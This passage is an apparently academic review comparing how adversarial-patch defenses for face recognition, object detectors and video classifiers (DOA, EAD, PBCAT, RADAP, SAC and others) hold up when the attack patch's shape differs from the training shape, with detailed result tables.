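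Lingxuan Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested DOA on face recognition in *Embodied Active Defense*. Lingxuan Wu is not the Tong Wu who developed DOA. The team reconstructed 3D faces from celebrity photographs, put flat adversarial glasses on them and tried to fool a 50-layer ArcFace network. The glasses covered 8%, 10% or 12% of the image.

They chose the colors in four ways. MIM is a gradient attack with momentum. EoT averages the gradient over random changes such as rotation and lighting. GenAP searches only among patterns that a face-generating network can produce, and 3DAdv does the same and also makes the pattern work from several viewpoints. The table gives each attack's success rate against the DOA network.

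| Attack | Dodging, 8% | Dodging, 10% | Dodging, 12% | Impersonation, 8% | Impersonation, 10% | Impersonation, 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 75.28% | 78.65% | 80.90% | 95.50% | 95.50% | 94.38% |
| EoT | 67.42% | 75.28% | 82.02% | 89.89% | 93.26% | 93.26% |
| GenAP | 87.64% | 97.75% | 94.38% | 96.63% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 3DAdv | 95.51% | 98.88% | 100.0% | 89.89% | 96.63% | 100.0% |

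The undefended network did only slightly worse, with attack success rates between 89% and 100%. DOA also reduced accuracy on ordinary pairs from 88.86% to 79.55%, nearly the same loss as in *RADAP*.

The area of the glasses probably doesn't explain this failure. Wu, Yang and colleagues scaled the original training rectangles to their smaller images, so the rectangles should still cover about 10% of the image. Attacks with glasses covering only 8% still succeeded in at least two thirds of cases.

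The training attack, however, may have been far too weak. According to the main text, it took 10 steps of size 2 on a scale of 255, so it could move a pixel by at most 20 levels. The test attacks MIM and EoT took 150 steps of size 1.5, enough to move a pixel by 225 levels. The original face training also used more and larger steps. With a limit of 20 levels, a rectangle that starts grey stays nearly grey, so training on it teaches a network to cope with missing pixels but not with strongly misleading ones.

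According to an appendix, however, Wu, Yang and colleagues kept the original settings except for the rectangle's size. If that is correct, weak training attacks can't explain the failure. The change from closed-set to open-set recognition might still explain it, because the original method trains a network to name known people rather than to produce reliable embeddings for people it hasn't seen.

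The dodging results also allow a comparison between fine noise and other patterns. With glasses covering 8% of the image, the two attacks that choose each pixel freely succeeded in 67.42% and 75.28% of cases, while the two that use a face-generating network succeeded in 87.64% and 95.51%. All four attacks use glasses of the same shape and area, so the difference must come from the pattern inside the frames or the way the attack finds it. This fits the idea that DOA trains networks to resist the kind of noise that fills the training rectangles. But the impersonation results don't show the same difference, and the dodging percentages appear to be based on only 89 pairs of photographs.

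### Attacks without access to the network

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), which develops the same simulation further, repeats the white-box results for 8% glasses and adds black-box attacks. DOA helped much more against the black-box attacks. Two attacks that repeatedly query the network succeeded at impersonation 100% of the time without a defense, but 34.83% and 16.86% of the time against DOA. For dodging, their success rates fell from 96% each to 53.93% and 28.09%.

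The DOA network had therefore gained some robustness to adversarial glasses. Colors that fooled it still existed, as the white-box attacks proved, but an attacker without access to the gradients found them less often. DOA made less difference to attacks developed on a substitute network, which succeeded at dodging in 44% and 35% of cases without a defense, and in 30.33% and 31.46% with DOA.

In the same study, DOA worked well on simulated everyday objects. White-box attacks with patches covering 20% of the object's bounding box succeeded between 93.72% and 100% of the time on the undefended network, but only about 7% of the time after DOA. The network faced more than one projected shape because the patches' outlines varied with the viewing angle. A stronger attack still succeeded in 59.75% of cases, so the low success rates partly reflect how the standard attacks searched. The object network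 was also trained on patches covering 20% of the box and used a different architecture from the face network, so its success doesn't show which change would have helped on faces.

### What real accessories would add

The clearest successes of rectangle training against eyeglass frames, including those reported by Li and Ji and in *FACESEC*, all involve VGGFace. Repeating the original training on an ArcFace network, with the same number and size of attack steps, would show whether that success depends on the architecture. The comparison would also need an attack with the training rectangle, to tell whether any failure against eyeglass frames comes from poor training or from poor transfer between shapes.

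These tests all place the accessories on digital images or simulated faces. *Face De-Identification* describes newer attacks that could test other aspects of transfer on real people. One prints a universal pattern on a fabric face mask and models how the fabric follows the contours of the face, which is more realistic than stretching two flat halves. Others alter the 3D form of the face, partly because anti-spoofing systems can detect flat accessories. Altering the form also changes shadows and depth, so a flat mask of changeable pixels no longer fully describes the attack.

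A sticker on a hat would be especially useful for studying shape because it is rectangular, like the patches in DOA training, but lies above most of the face. If a DOA network withstood glasses but failed against a hat sticker of the same area, location would explain the failure better than shape.

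## Tests on object detectors, general classifiers and video

On faces, the protection from rectangle training depended heavily on the network and the training settings, which made the effect of shape hard to isolate. Tests on other tasks include attack shapes that wouldn't fit on a face, such as a whole outfit or a border around every video frame.

### Ellipses and diamonds on simulated cars

An object detector draws a labeled box around each object in a picture. Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps a real object's box closely enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but usually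 lowers precision. Average precision is the mean precision across all recall levels for one kind of object, and mAP is the mean of these scores across all kinds. A patch can lower mAP by hiding objects or by creating false boxes, so mAP is not comparable with robust accuracy.

Wu, Yang and colleagues, who tested DOA on simulated faces, also developed a different defense, Embodied Active Defense (EAD), which can move its camera. At each step, one part combines the new picture with information from earlier ones and makes a prediction, and another part decides where to turn the camera next. Training included rectangular patches, but they were filled with random colors, so EAD never trained against an attack.

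The shape test uses computer-generated cars and the YOLOv5 detector. The patches cover 4% of the image, and the attacker has full access to the network. The table gives each defense's mAP, averaged over three gradient attacks (PGD, MIM and TIM). TIM smooths the gradient so the pattern depends less on its exact position.

| Defense | No attack | Rectangle | Ellipse | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
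| None | 63.4 | 49.5 | 56.4 | 59.2 |
| JPEG compression | 62.7 | 53.2 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 64.7 | 60.3 | 64.5 | 65.3 |
| SAC, trained on PGD patches | 63.4 | 48.8 | 52.5 | 56.7 |
| PatchZero, trained on PGD patches | 63.4 | 50.6 | 57.0 | 59.6 |
| EAD | 75.9 | 63.6 | 70.3 | 71.7 |

Both EAD and the undefended detector scored higher against the unfamiliar shapes than against rectangles. On average, the undefended detector lost 13.9 points to rectangles, 7.0 to ellipses and 4.2 to diamonds. A high score against diamonds is therefore not, by itself, evidence that EAD's protection transfers to other shapes.

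It's unclear why diamonds do the least harm. A square turned by 45 degrees is a diamond with the same area, boundary length and compactness. The order would make sense if the ellipse and diamond had been cut from the same rectangle, leaving them 79% and 50% of its area, but Wu, Yang and colleagues state that they kept the area fixed.

Most of EAD's advantage was also present without an attack. It led the undefended detector by 12.5 points on clean images, and by an average of 14.1 points with rectangles, 13.9 with ellipses and 12.5 with diamonds. EAD's benefit was clearer in a driving simulator with patches on billboards, where both systems scored 46.6 without an attack. Three attacks each lowered EAD's score by about 7 points and the undefended detector's by 12 to 16, but that test did not vary the patch's shape.

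The two defenses trained on adversarial examples, SAC and PatchZero, look for a patch and blank it out. Neither improved the average score against rectangles by more than about one point, so they had little robustness that could transfer to other shapes. SAC scored almost four points lower against ellipses than using no defense. Local gradient smoothing, which needs no training and dampens areas with abrupt color changes, lost the fewest points. It sometimes scored higher under attack than on clean images, which suggests that the attacks did not work well against it.

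### How much comes from looking again

Wu, Yang and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of EAD for faces only, using adversarial glasses that work from several viewpoints. The table shows how often the wearer successfully impersonated someone else.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Undefended network, one view | 98.00% |
| Ordinary network, several random views | 76.77% |
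| Network trained to combine views, random views | 30.77% |
| The same, with learned camera movements | 11.34% |
| The same, with random-color patches in training | 7.21% |

Combining and choosing views accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Patch training removed only about four of the 98 percentage points. The split might differ for cars, but EAD's results on ellipses and diamonds are weak evidence about rectangle training, because the system can also cope with a patch of any shape by viewing the object from the side.

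### From small patches to whole outfits

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained person detectors on small patches and tested them on adversarial clothing. They left DOA out of the comparison because it would be too slow. DOA searches for one rectangle per image, but a detector needs a patch on every object. At up to 2,000 positions per object, a picture with five people would take about 10,000 passes through the network for each training step.

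Their method, PBCAT, replaces the search with a cheaper procedure:

1. Place a square at a random position near the center of an object's box. Its side is √2/5 of the box's diagonal, so it covers 16% of a square box.
2. Divide it into 64 smaller squares and compute the gradient of the loss once.
3. Keep the half of the small squares where the gradient is largest, and change their pixels by up to a quarter of the full range.
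4. Add faint noise to the whole image, with a limit of 4 on the 0–255 scale.

Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The method also updates the network with the same gradient it uses to update the attack, so training takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

The tests used three attacks that try to hide people from a detector, all with full access to it. AdvPatch uses a single patch, AdvTexture covers clothing with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT produces patterns that resemble camouflage. Li and colleagues don't report what share of the person the clothing covers, but the clothing attacks cover most of the person's surface. The figures are average precision for detecting people with Faster R-CNN, a common detector, with a required overlap of 50% between predicted and true boxes.

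| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Whole squares only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole squares and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the small squares and faint noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The detector trained only on squares failed completely against clothing. It also did slightly worse than the undefended detector against AdvPatch, so its training had not protected it even against a single patch. The clothing results therefore can't show how well such protection transfers to other shapes.

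Comparing the two detectors trained with faint noise is more useful. The one also trained on whole squares scored 16.7 points higher against AdvPatch, but 5.6 lower against AdvTexture and 20.1 lower against AdvCaT. Training on squares may therefore have made the detector more resistant to patches but less resistant to adversarial clothing. The comparison is inexact because the noise-only detector comes from earlier work, although Li and colleagues mostly followed its training recipe.

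PBCAT, whose training masks are no longer solid squares, did much better against clothing. Breaking up the square doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because keeping a random half of the pieces raised the AdvCaT score by 27.5 points but lowered the AdvTexture score by 10.7. The choice of pieces matters too, and when single pixels were selected, the detector scored 59.4 against AdvCaT but only 20.4 against AdvTexture.

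Training on larger patches didn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues split each patch into 16 pieces instead of 64 and increased the original square from 16% of a square box to 36% and then 64%. The AdvTexture score fell from 50.8 to 49.1 and then 24.6, while the AdvCaT score fell from 46.2 to 38.5 and then rose to 43.6. They suspect that large patches destroy so much of the object that the detector can't learn from what remains. So even if area determines how hard an attack is to resist, training on larger patches doesn't always prepare a detector for larger attacks.

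The results also depend on the detector. With PBCAT training, the FCOS detector scored 55.1 against AdvTexture and 26.0 against AdvCaT. DN-DETR, which uses a different architecture, scored 16.8 and 56.8. Both attacks put patterns on clothing, so the area and outline of the mask probably can't explain the reversal. Similarly, in the face tests, VGGFace and FaceNet were most vulnerable to different accessories.

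### Borders around video frames

The most direct test of transfer to a thin frame used video classifiers. In *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, Lo and Patel (2020) trained networks to recognize human actions in UCF-101, a set of 13,320 short videos. They attacked each 112×112 video frame with a 30×30 square, a 10-pixel-wide border or 100 scattered pixels. The attacker had full access to the network and could give the chosen pixels any value. To save time, Lo and Patel placed the square at random in each video frame instead of searching for the most damaging position, as DOA does.

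The square covers 7.2% of the frame, the border 32.5% and the scattered pixels 0.8%. The table shows robust accuracy for networks that were each trained on one kind of attack.

| Training | No attack | Square | Border | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Squares | 82.6% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 17.6% |
| Borders | 84.6% | 3.9% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Scattered pixels | 83.5% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 69.5% |
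| Faint noise on the whole frame | 78.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% |

Training on squares raised accuracy against borders from 1.6% to 54.0%, even though the border has four and a half times the square's area and a compactness of only 0.08. Protection can therefore transfer to a thin outline with a large hole. It can also transfer to a shape with a much larger area, although the border leaves uncovered the middle of the picture, where much of the action is likely to be.

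Transfer in the other direction almost completely failed. The network trained on borders classified only 3.9% of the videos correctly when the attacker used squares. The position of the adversarial pixels could explain why. If every position is equally likely, about 42% of the random squares overlap the area that the border covers, so training on squares often includes adversarial pixels there. Training on borders never includes any in the central 92×92 pixels.

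Neither area nor boundary length predicts the scores of the square-trained network. The scattered pixels did the most damage, although they cover the smallest area and have a shorter boundary than the border (400 pixels against 816, if no two touch). Compactness matches the order of the scores, at 0.79 for the square, 0.08 for the border and 0.008 for the scattered pixels. But the network was likely to do best on the shape it trained on, so compactness only helps predict the order of the other two. Scattered pixels may also be a different kind of problem, because training on faint noise protected well against them but not at all against borders.

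These attacks took only five steps, compared with 300 for the eyeglass attacks, and the networks were also trained against five-step attacks. A longer attack might lower all the scores and change the difference between squares and borders.

### The same defense against squares, but not against borders

Lo and Patel also trained networks on squares, faint noise and clean videos together. The AVG method adds up the losses on all three, while the MAX method uses only the clean videos and the attack with the higher loss. Their own method, MultiBN, gives each type of input its own batch normalization, a step that rescales the network's features to a standard mean and spread. A smaller network identifies the type of input and selects the matching normalization. They trained none of these networks on borders.

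The first two networks in the table are video classifiers trained on UCF-101, and the third is trained on HMDB-51, another set of action videos. The last classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. Its 12×12 training square covers 14% of the image, and a 3-pixel border covers 34%. Each cell gives robust accuracy against squares, then against borders.

| Network and data | AVG | MAX | MultiBN |
|---|---|---|---|
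| 3D ResNeXt-101, UCF-101 | 51.4% / 18.5% | 31.0% / 5.8% | 58.6% / 44.3% |
| 3D Wide ResNet-50, UCF-101 | 55.6% / 3.5% | 12.2% / 2.3% | 59.9% / 48.1% |
| 3D ResNeXt-101, HMDB-51 | 17.1% / 2.8% | 16.0% / 0.1% | 23.7% / 7.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 53.6% / 60.5% | 60.0% / 54.6% | 74.9% / 66.7% |

On Wide ResNet-50, AVG and MultiBN scored similarly against squares, at 55.6% and 59.9%, but their scores against borders were 3.5% and 48.1%. A network's score against the training shape is therefore a poor predictor of its score against another shape. The mask's geometry can't explain the gap between the two networks on borders, since both were tested with the same squares and borders.

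Normalization seems to play a large part. In a version of MultiBN where Lo and Patel selected the normalization by hand, accuracy against borders was 57.0% with the normalization trained on squares and 1.9% with the one trained on faint noise. The convolutional filters were the same in both cases. Lo and Patel argue that different attacks produce features with different distributions, so a single normalization can't fit all of them well. This may be why AVG's protection against squares did not extend to borders on video.

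On CIFAR-10, protection carried over well with all three methods, and AVG even did better against borders than against squares. The traffic-sign networks trained with DOA, which also use 32×32 images, were more robust than the face networks to attacks unlike those in training. But the CIFAR-10 and video tests also differ in their networks and relative patch sizes, so image size may not explain the difference.

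### When the attacker chooses the outline

All of these tests fix the mask's shape before the attack begins. In *Shape Matters*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) instead let the attacker deform the patch while also optimizing its contents. They report that this gives stronger attacks on image classifiers for traffic signs and ImageNet photographs than earlier methods. In terms of the mask formula, the attacker now looks for

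maximize over M in S and over δ: L( f(x + M·δ; θ), y )

where S is the set of masks that the attacker may use. A test with a fixed shape picks one M from this set and optimizes only δ. If both searches find the best solution, the attacker who can choose M does at least as well on every image as one who has to use any particular mask in S.

The difference can be large even if no single shape is especially harmful, because different shapes may fool the network on different images. Suppose a network withstands each of three shapes on 90% of images. If each shape fools it on a different 10%, an attacker who picks the best shape for each image lowers robust accuracy to 70%. Lo and Patel's results show a similar effect across kinds of attack. Their network trained on squares scored between 12.5% and 69.0% against squares, borders, scattered pixels and faint noise separately, but it classified only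 7.9% of the videos correctly both without an attack and under all four attacks.

An attacker who knows the network can also look for its particular weaknesses. For example, if the training rectangles rarely reached one side of the face, the attacker can extend the patch's outline in that direction. A patch with a fixed shape, such as a heart or ellipse, would reveal this gap only by chance.

Searching for a patch outline is difficult because each pixel is either inside the mask or outside it, so the loss jumps when the outline crosses a pixel. Chen and colleagues' method describes the outline by a central point and a set of rays, according to *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023). The attacker adjusts only the rays, and connecting their ends gives the patch's edge. Multiplying all the ray lengths by the same factor changes the area but not the shape,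 so outlines of equal area are easy to compare.

But an outline with one ray length in each direction can't have a hole or separate pieces. It can be a star or a lopsided blob, but not a pair of glasses, a border or a group of stickers. A defense that works against this attack could therefore still fail against eyeglass frames, which are outside the set S.

The cross-modal paper also criticizes the shapes as too sharp to look natural. Its attack starts from circles and uses differential evolution, a method that repeatedly combines and mutates a population of candidates and keeps the best. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) uses the same method to attack face recognition in near-infrared light without access to the network's gradients. It varies the distance and angle of each corner point and joins the points with a smooth curve. It also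 uses several patches at once, so a mask can have separate pieces, which a single set of rays can't produce.

Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, optimize the patches' shape, location, number and content together. They argue that handling these factors separately, as earlier attacks often do, makes the attack less effective. For instance, the best shape for a patch on the forehead may work poorly on the cheek.

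These attacks are strong because they can vary the patch in several ways, but that freedom also makes them hard to interpret as tests of shape transfer. If one of them defeated a DOA network, the cause could be a new outline, a better position or a more thorough search. A fair control would attack the same network with a rectangle of equal area that can change its position and proportions, using the same number of optimization steps. If the network withstood the rectangle but failed against the freeform patch, the outline would be the likely cause.

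## What changes when the training shapes vary

Most of the experiments so far trained on rectangles and varied the shape of the attack. Finding out what rectangles fail to teach requires the reverse: varying the training shape and keeping the rest fixed. Liu and colleagues did this while developing RADAP, the face-recognition defense that they compared with DOA. RADAP doesn't train the recognizer to withstand adversarial pixels. It trains a second network to find them, and then blanks them out. It has four steps:

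1. Train the face recognizer on photographs with random irregular regions blanked out, so that it can cope with missing parts of a face.
2. Run a dodging attack on this recognizer through random irregular masks, to produce example patches.
3. Train a segmenter, a network that marks each pixel as patch or not patch, on these examples.
4. At test time, adjust the marked area with a procedure called split and fill, and blank it out.

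The irregular regions in steps 1 and 2 are F-masks, the same kind of random shape that the team used to test DOA.

### How to make an F-mask

Liu and colleagues took the method from FMix, an earlier technique for mixing training images. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, it works as follows.

1. Draw a random complex number for every spatial frequency, with real and imaginary parts from a standard normal distribution. Each number sets the strength and position of one pattern of light and dark waves.
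2. Divide each number by its frequency raised to the power δ. With δ = 3, for example, doubling the frequency weakens a wave by a factor of eight.
3. Add up all the waves with an inverse Fourier transform, and keep the real part as a grey image.
4. Pick an area share λ at random between two limits. Set the brightest λHW pixels to 1 and the rest to 0.

The parameter δ controls the mask's outline. If δ were zero, fine and broad waves would be equally strong, and the brightest pixels would be scattered like static. A larger δ gives fewer, smoother blobs, though the mask can still have holes or separate pieces. λ sets the area independently, so F-masks would suit an experiment that varies compactness at constant area.

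For the example patches, λ ranged from 2% to 30%, or about 250 to 3,760 pixels of a 112×112 photograph. The number of PGD steps varied at random between 1 and 1,000, so the segmenter learned from both weak and strong patches. For the blanked regions in step 1, λ ranged from 0 to 100%, so on average half the photograph was missing.

### Training the segmenter on rectangles or F-masks

The usual loss for a segmenter, binary cross-entropy, gives every pixel the same weight. Liu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the edges of the patch by multiplying each pixel's loss by e^g, where g measures how abruptly the true mask changes there. Along a straight edge, g is 4 by their formula, so a mistake on either side of the edge counts about 55 times as much as the same mistake elsewhere.

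The table shows how often the recognizer named the right person after RADAP blanked out the pixels the segmenter marked, without using split and fill. The figures come from Liu (2025), the journal version of the RADAP paper. The last row shows accuracy when the software blanked out exactly the attacked pixels, as a perfect segmenter would.

| Segmenter training | Glasses | Stickers | Respirator | Random rectangles | F-masks |
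|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles, usual loss | 78.55% | 92.53% | 86.47% | 92.11% | 65.87% |
| Rectangles, edge-weighted loss | 90.64% | 92.53% | 87.25% | 92.12% | 77.57% |
| F-masks, usual loss | 91.20% | 92.30% | 87.34% | 92.05% | 78.76% |
| F-masks, edge-weighted loss | 91.39% | 92.55% | 87.46% | 92.11% | 78.86% |
| Perfect segmenter | 91.42% | 92.56% | 87.46% | 92.12% | 78.90% |

This comparison is much easier to interpret than most of the earlier ones because the last row accounts for how much useful information each mask hides. The gap between a trained segmenter and the perfect one therefore shows how badly the trained segmenter handled the shape.

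With the usual loss function, the rectangle-trained segmenter was almost perfect on stickers and random rectangles and dropped one point on the respirator. It dropped 12.9 points on glasses and 13.0 on F-masks, the shapes with long boundaries for their area. Curved edges alone don't seem to explain these larger drops, because the respirator has them too.

Training on F-masks instead of rectangles closed about 98% of the gap on glasses and 99% on F-masks. Training on rectangles with the edge-weighted loss closed 94% and 90%, so misplaced edges probably caused most of the failure. With that loss, switching from rectangles to F-masks added only 0.8 points on glasses and 1.3 on F-masks, which could partly be chance variation between training runs.

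Small segmentation errors at the edges leave a larger share of a pair of glasses uncovered than of a square. Scaled down to a 112×112 photograph, the simplified narrow glasses described earlier measure 50×24 pixels, with bars 6 pixels wide. A segmenter that places every edge one pixel too far inward leaves about 32% of the glasses uncovered, compared with 11% of a 35×35 square. The number of missed pixels is roughly the boundary length multiplied by the size of the error, so this kind of defense misses more pixels when the boundary is longer.

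The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of shape. Liu and colleagues don't give the size or number of the training rectangles, so the two sets of training patches may also have differed in area. They also varied the training shapes only for the segmenter. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was about 94% in all four versions, which suggests that all four used the same recognizer, trained with F-mask blanking.

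### Blanking without adversarial pixels

Step 1 of RADAP is FCutout, Liu and colleagues' variant of Cutout, a common training technique that blanks out random rectangles. FCutout blanks out F-masks instead. Unlike DOA, neither technique puts adversarial pixels in the chosen area. The table gives the recognizer's accuracy with the adversarial patch in view, then with exactly the attacked pixels blanked out.

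| Recognizer training | Glasses | Stickers | Respirator | Random rectangles | F-masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% / 64.23% | 0.04% / 82.96% | 0.00% / 61.95% | 14.12% / 79.27% | 5.51% / 55.32% |
| Cutout | 0.00% / 88.70% | 0.05% / 90.83% | 0.00% / 83.08% | 13.85% / 90.82% | 5.71% / 71.93% |
| FCutout | 0.00% / 91.42% | 0.32% / 92.56% | 0.00% / 87.46% | 17.22% / 92.12% | 6.40% / 78.90% |

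When the patch was visible, neither technique helped much, and accuracy against glasses stayed at zero. Adversarial pixels over the eyes can still fool a network that can recognize a face with the eyes hidden. This fits the idea that weak training attacks caused DOA's failure in the simulated 3D face tests.

Once the patch was hidden, however, training on blank rectangles carried over well to other shapes. Cutout raised accuracy on faces with blanked-out glasses by 24.5 points, and switching to F-masks (FCutout) added another 2.7. The switch added more for the respirator (4.4 points) and for F-masks themselves (7.0). Some of these added gains may come from the masks' area rather than their shape, because FCutout can hide nearly the whole face and Liu and colleagues don't say how large their Cutout rectangles were.

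FCutout also had no cost on unaltered photographs. Accuracy rose from 89.43% with ordinary training to 92.97% with Cutout and 94.09% with FCutout.

### A defense that expects squares

The edge-weighted loss repairs a weakness that a segmenter learns from its training data. A defense's rules can also contain an assumption about shape. *Segment and Complete* (Jiang Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) describes SAC, a defense for object detectors that did poorly in the simulated-car tests. A different Liu, Xiaoliang Liu, led the work on RADAP.

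SAC trains its segmenter on square patches of 100×100 pixels, first with patches made to fool the detector and then with patches made to fool the segmenter itself. Because an attacker may trick the segmenter into missing part of a patch, SAC then fills in the missing part:

1. Take a square of side s at every position in the image, for several values of s.
2. Count the pixels in which this square differs from the area that the segmenter marked.
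3. If the count is at most γs², blank out the whole square.
4. If no square qualifies, raise γ and try again. It starts at 0.1, goes to 0.37, 0.56 and 0.69, and ends just below 1.

If the true patch is a square of one of these sizes, and the segmenter's errors stay within the limit, this procedure must cover all of it. Suppose the segmenter marks m pixels, and k of them lie inside a candidate square of side s. The two areas then differ in m + s² − 2k pixels. Since γ is always below 1, the square can qualify only if it contains more than half of the marked pixels. Shape completion therefore does nothing for patches of other shapes when no single square contains that many.

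This is easy for compact shapes. With perfect segmentation, a disc differs from a square of the same area and center in 0.18s² pixels, and a diamond in 0.34s², so both qualify by the second value of γ. Glasses are much harder. For the narrow 100×48 pair on a 224×224 photograph, with squares whose sides are 25, 50, 75 and 100 pixels, no square qualifies until γ reaches 0.69, and then only the 100-pixel squares do. A 100-pixel square can slide up and down by 52 pixels and still contain the glasses, and SAC blanks out every qualifying position. It would hide a block of about 102×152 pixels, or 31% of the photograph, to remove glasses that cover 6.5%.

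Jiang Liu and colleagues tested SAC on rectangles, circles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses, none of which it had trained on. Each shape had about as many pixels as a square 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels wide. The attacker knew the defense. Because the patch might not be square, the researchers blanked out both the completed squares and everything else the segmenter had marked. They report strong robustness to all five shapes, but show the scores only as graphs. The shapes were all solid, in one piece and at least fairly compact, so the test provides little evidence about eyeglass frames.

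The next table shows RADAP's results on harder shapes. SAC protects a recognizer trained with Cutout, and the attacker ignores the defense. The last row shows how far SAC falls short of blanking out exactly the right pixels for the same recognizer.

| | Glasses | Stickers | Respirator | Random rectangles | F-masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 30.76% | 90.66% | 79.24% | 88.98% | 21.83% |
| Perfect segmenter | 88.70% | 90.83% | 83.08% | 90.82% | 71.93% |
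| Shortfall (points) | 57.9 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 50.1 |

SAC lost the most on the same two shapes as the rectangle-trained segmenter, but its losses were about four times as large. The stickers caused almost no loss, even though they are in three pieces. If the pieces are equal in size, a square around one holds only a third of the marked pixels, so completion adds nothing. SAC then relies on the segmenter's own markings, which may be accurate enough for straight-sided patches.

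SAC can fail on glasses by leaving adversarial pixels in view or by hiding too much of the face. Results with different recognizers suggest that hiding too much was a large part of the problem. SAC reached only 3.69% on glasses with an ordinarily trained recognizer, but 30.76% with one trained with Cutout, which makes a recognizer better at coping with missing pixels. Cutout gave no protection when the adversarial glasses were in view, so an improvement this large suggests that, in many photographs, SAC had removed most of the glasses and too much of the face around them.

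SAC showed the same weakness with three other recognizers, scoring between 11.61% and 24.75% on glasses. RADAP without split and fill scored between 91.25% and 93.87%, although its segmenter had trained only on patches made for MobileFaceNet.

### When the attacker knows the defense

These scores are for an attacker who optimizes the patch against the recognizer alone. An adaptive attacker also optimizes it to mislead the segmenter. The segmenter marks a pixel as part of a patch if that is more likely than not. This yes-or-no decision gives no useful gradient, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with a smooth curve when computing the attack.

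The table gives each defense's accuracy without and then with adaptation.

| Defense | Glasses | Stickers | Respirator | Random rectangles | F-masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 29.96% / 1.33% | 32.44% / 2.94% | 0.02% / 0.00% | 39.90% / 21.48% | 14.19% / 7.29% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 47.26% / 18.09% | 60.75% / 25.11% | 13.35% / 0.00% | 54.90% / 28.47% | 22.40% / 9.53% |
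| PatchCleanser | 5.18% / 5.18% | 63.21% / 63.21% | 0.44% / 0.44% | 49.30% / 49.30% | 12.10% / 12.10% |
| SAC | 30.76% / 14.42% | 90.66% / 88.88% | 79.24% / 69.83% | 88.98% / 85.37% | 21.83% / 26.29% |
| RADAP without split and fill | 91.39% / 16.45% | 92.55% / 71.90% | 87.46% / 4.61% | 92.11% / 61.38% | 78.86% / 26.40% |
| RADAP | 84.72% / 82.85% | 91.28% / 91.15% | 83.55% / 81.81% | 89.97% / 89.76% | 69.79% / 69.75% |

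Adaptive attacks erased most of the segmenter's gains from F-masks. Without split and fill, accuracy on glasses fell from 91.39% to 16.45%, about the same as SAC's. Accuracy on the respirator was even lower, although its compact shape had caused little trouble before. Training on varied shapes taught the segmenter to outline patches that aren't designed to evade it, but did not make it hard to fool.

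Split and fill restored most of the protection. It divides the 112×112 photograph into 64 cells of 14×14 pixels and blanks out only the cells in which the segmenter marks more than 14 of the 196 pixels. A bar of the glasses just two pixels wide triggers this if it runs all the way across a cell. The attacker therefore has to hide nearly all of the glasses from the segmenter, not just their edges.

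Like SAC's completion rule, this procedure adds pixels that the segmenter missed, but it doesn't require the patch to have a particular overall shape. It also hides parts of the face that were never attacked, which lowered accuracy on glasses by 6.7 points when the attacker did not adapt. With fewer, larger cells it hides too much, and with more, smaller cells it misses parts of the patch.

The adaptive scores are only upper limits on robustness. SAC's score on F-masks rose from 21.83% under the ordinary attack to 26.29% under the adaptive one. An attacker who knows the defense can still use the ordinary attack, and the strongest adaptive attack therefore does at least as much harm. So in at least this test, the adaptive attack was not the strongest possible.

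PatchCleanser's 5.18% on glasses is weak evidence about thin shapes, because it did even worse on the respirator, which is not thin. PatchCleanser has to cover the whole patch, so the patch's extent matters more than its outline. Liu and colleagues also say that PatchCleanser struggles with large patches.

### Examples of many shapes instead of training

A defender can also store examples of many shapes without training a network on them. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of 3,500 pairs of patches and images, with square, round, triangular and realistic outlines. To check a new image, the system divides it into a 5×5 grid and finds the stored examples most similar to each cell. It then prompts a vision-language model with the closest matches to decide whether the new image contains an adversarial patch.

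In tests with 65×65 patches designed to fool a ResNet-50 classifier, four examples raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 from 60.25% to 99.25%. Half the images were unaltered, so guessing would give about 50%.

Kazoom and colleagues argue that the system can recognize unusual outlines because it compares general visual similarity instead of geometry. But they don't report accuracy for each shape, so it's unclear whether square examples help the system find round patches or whether it needs examples of both. Removing all the round patches from the database and testing on round patches would answer this. The system also only decides whether an image contains a patch, so another method would have to recover the correct label.

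*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) detects a patch by its effect. It draws a box around the part of the image that most influences the classifier and pastes that part into an unimportant area of another image. If the classifier gives both images the same label, the method treats the boxed area as adversarial. This works for universal patches, but adversarial glasses made for one photograph may have no effect in another and could go undetected. The method also assumes that the patch is a single connected region.

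*Jujutsu* then uses a generative network to reconstruct what the patch covered. Judging by RADAP's results, reconstruction could help only a little with glasses, because a recognizer trained with FCutout reached 91.42% with the glasses blanked out perfectly, compared with 94.09% on unaltered photographs. It could help more with F-masks, where the corresponding score was 78.90%.

### Training the classifier on other shapes

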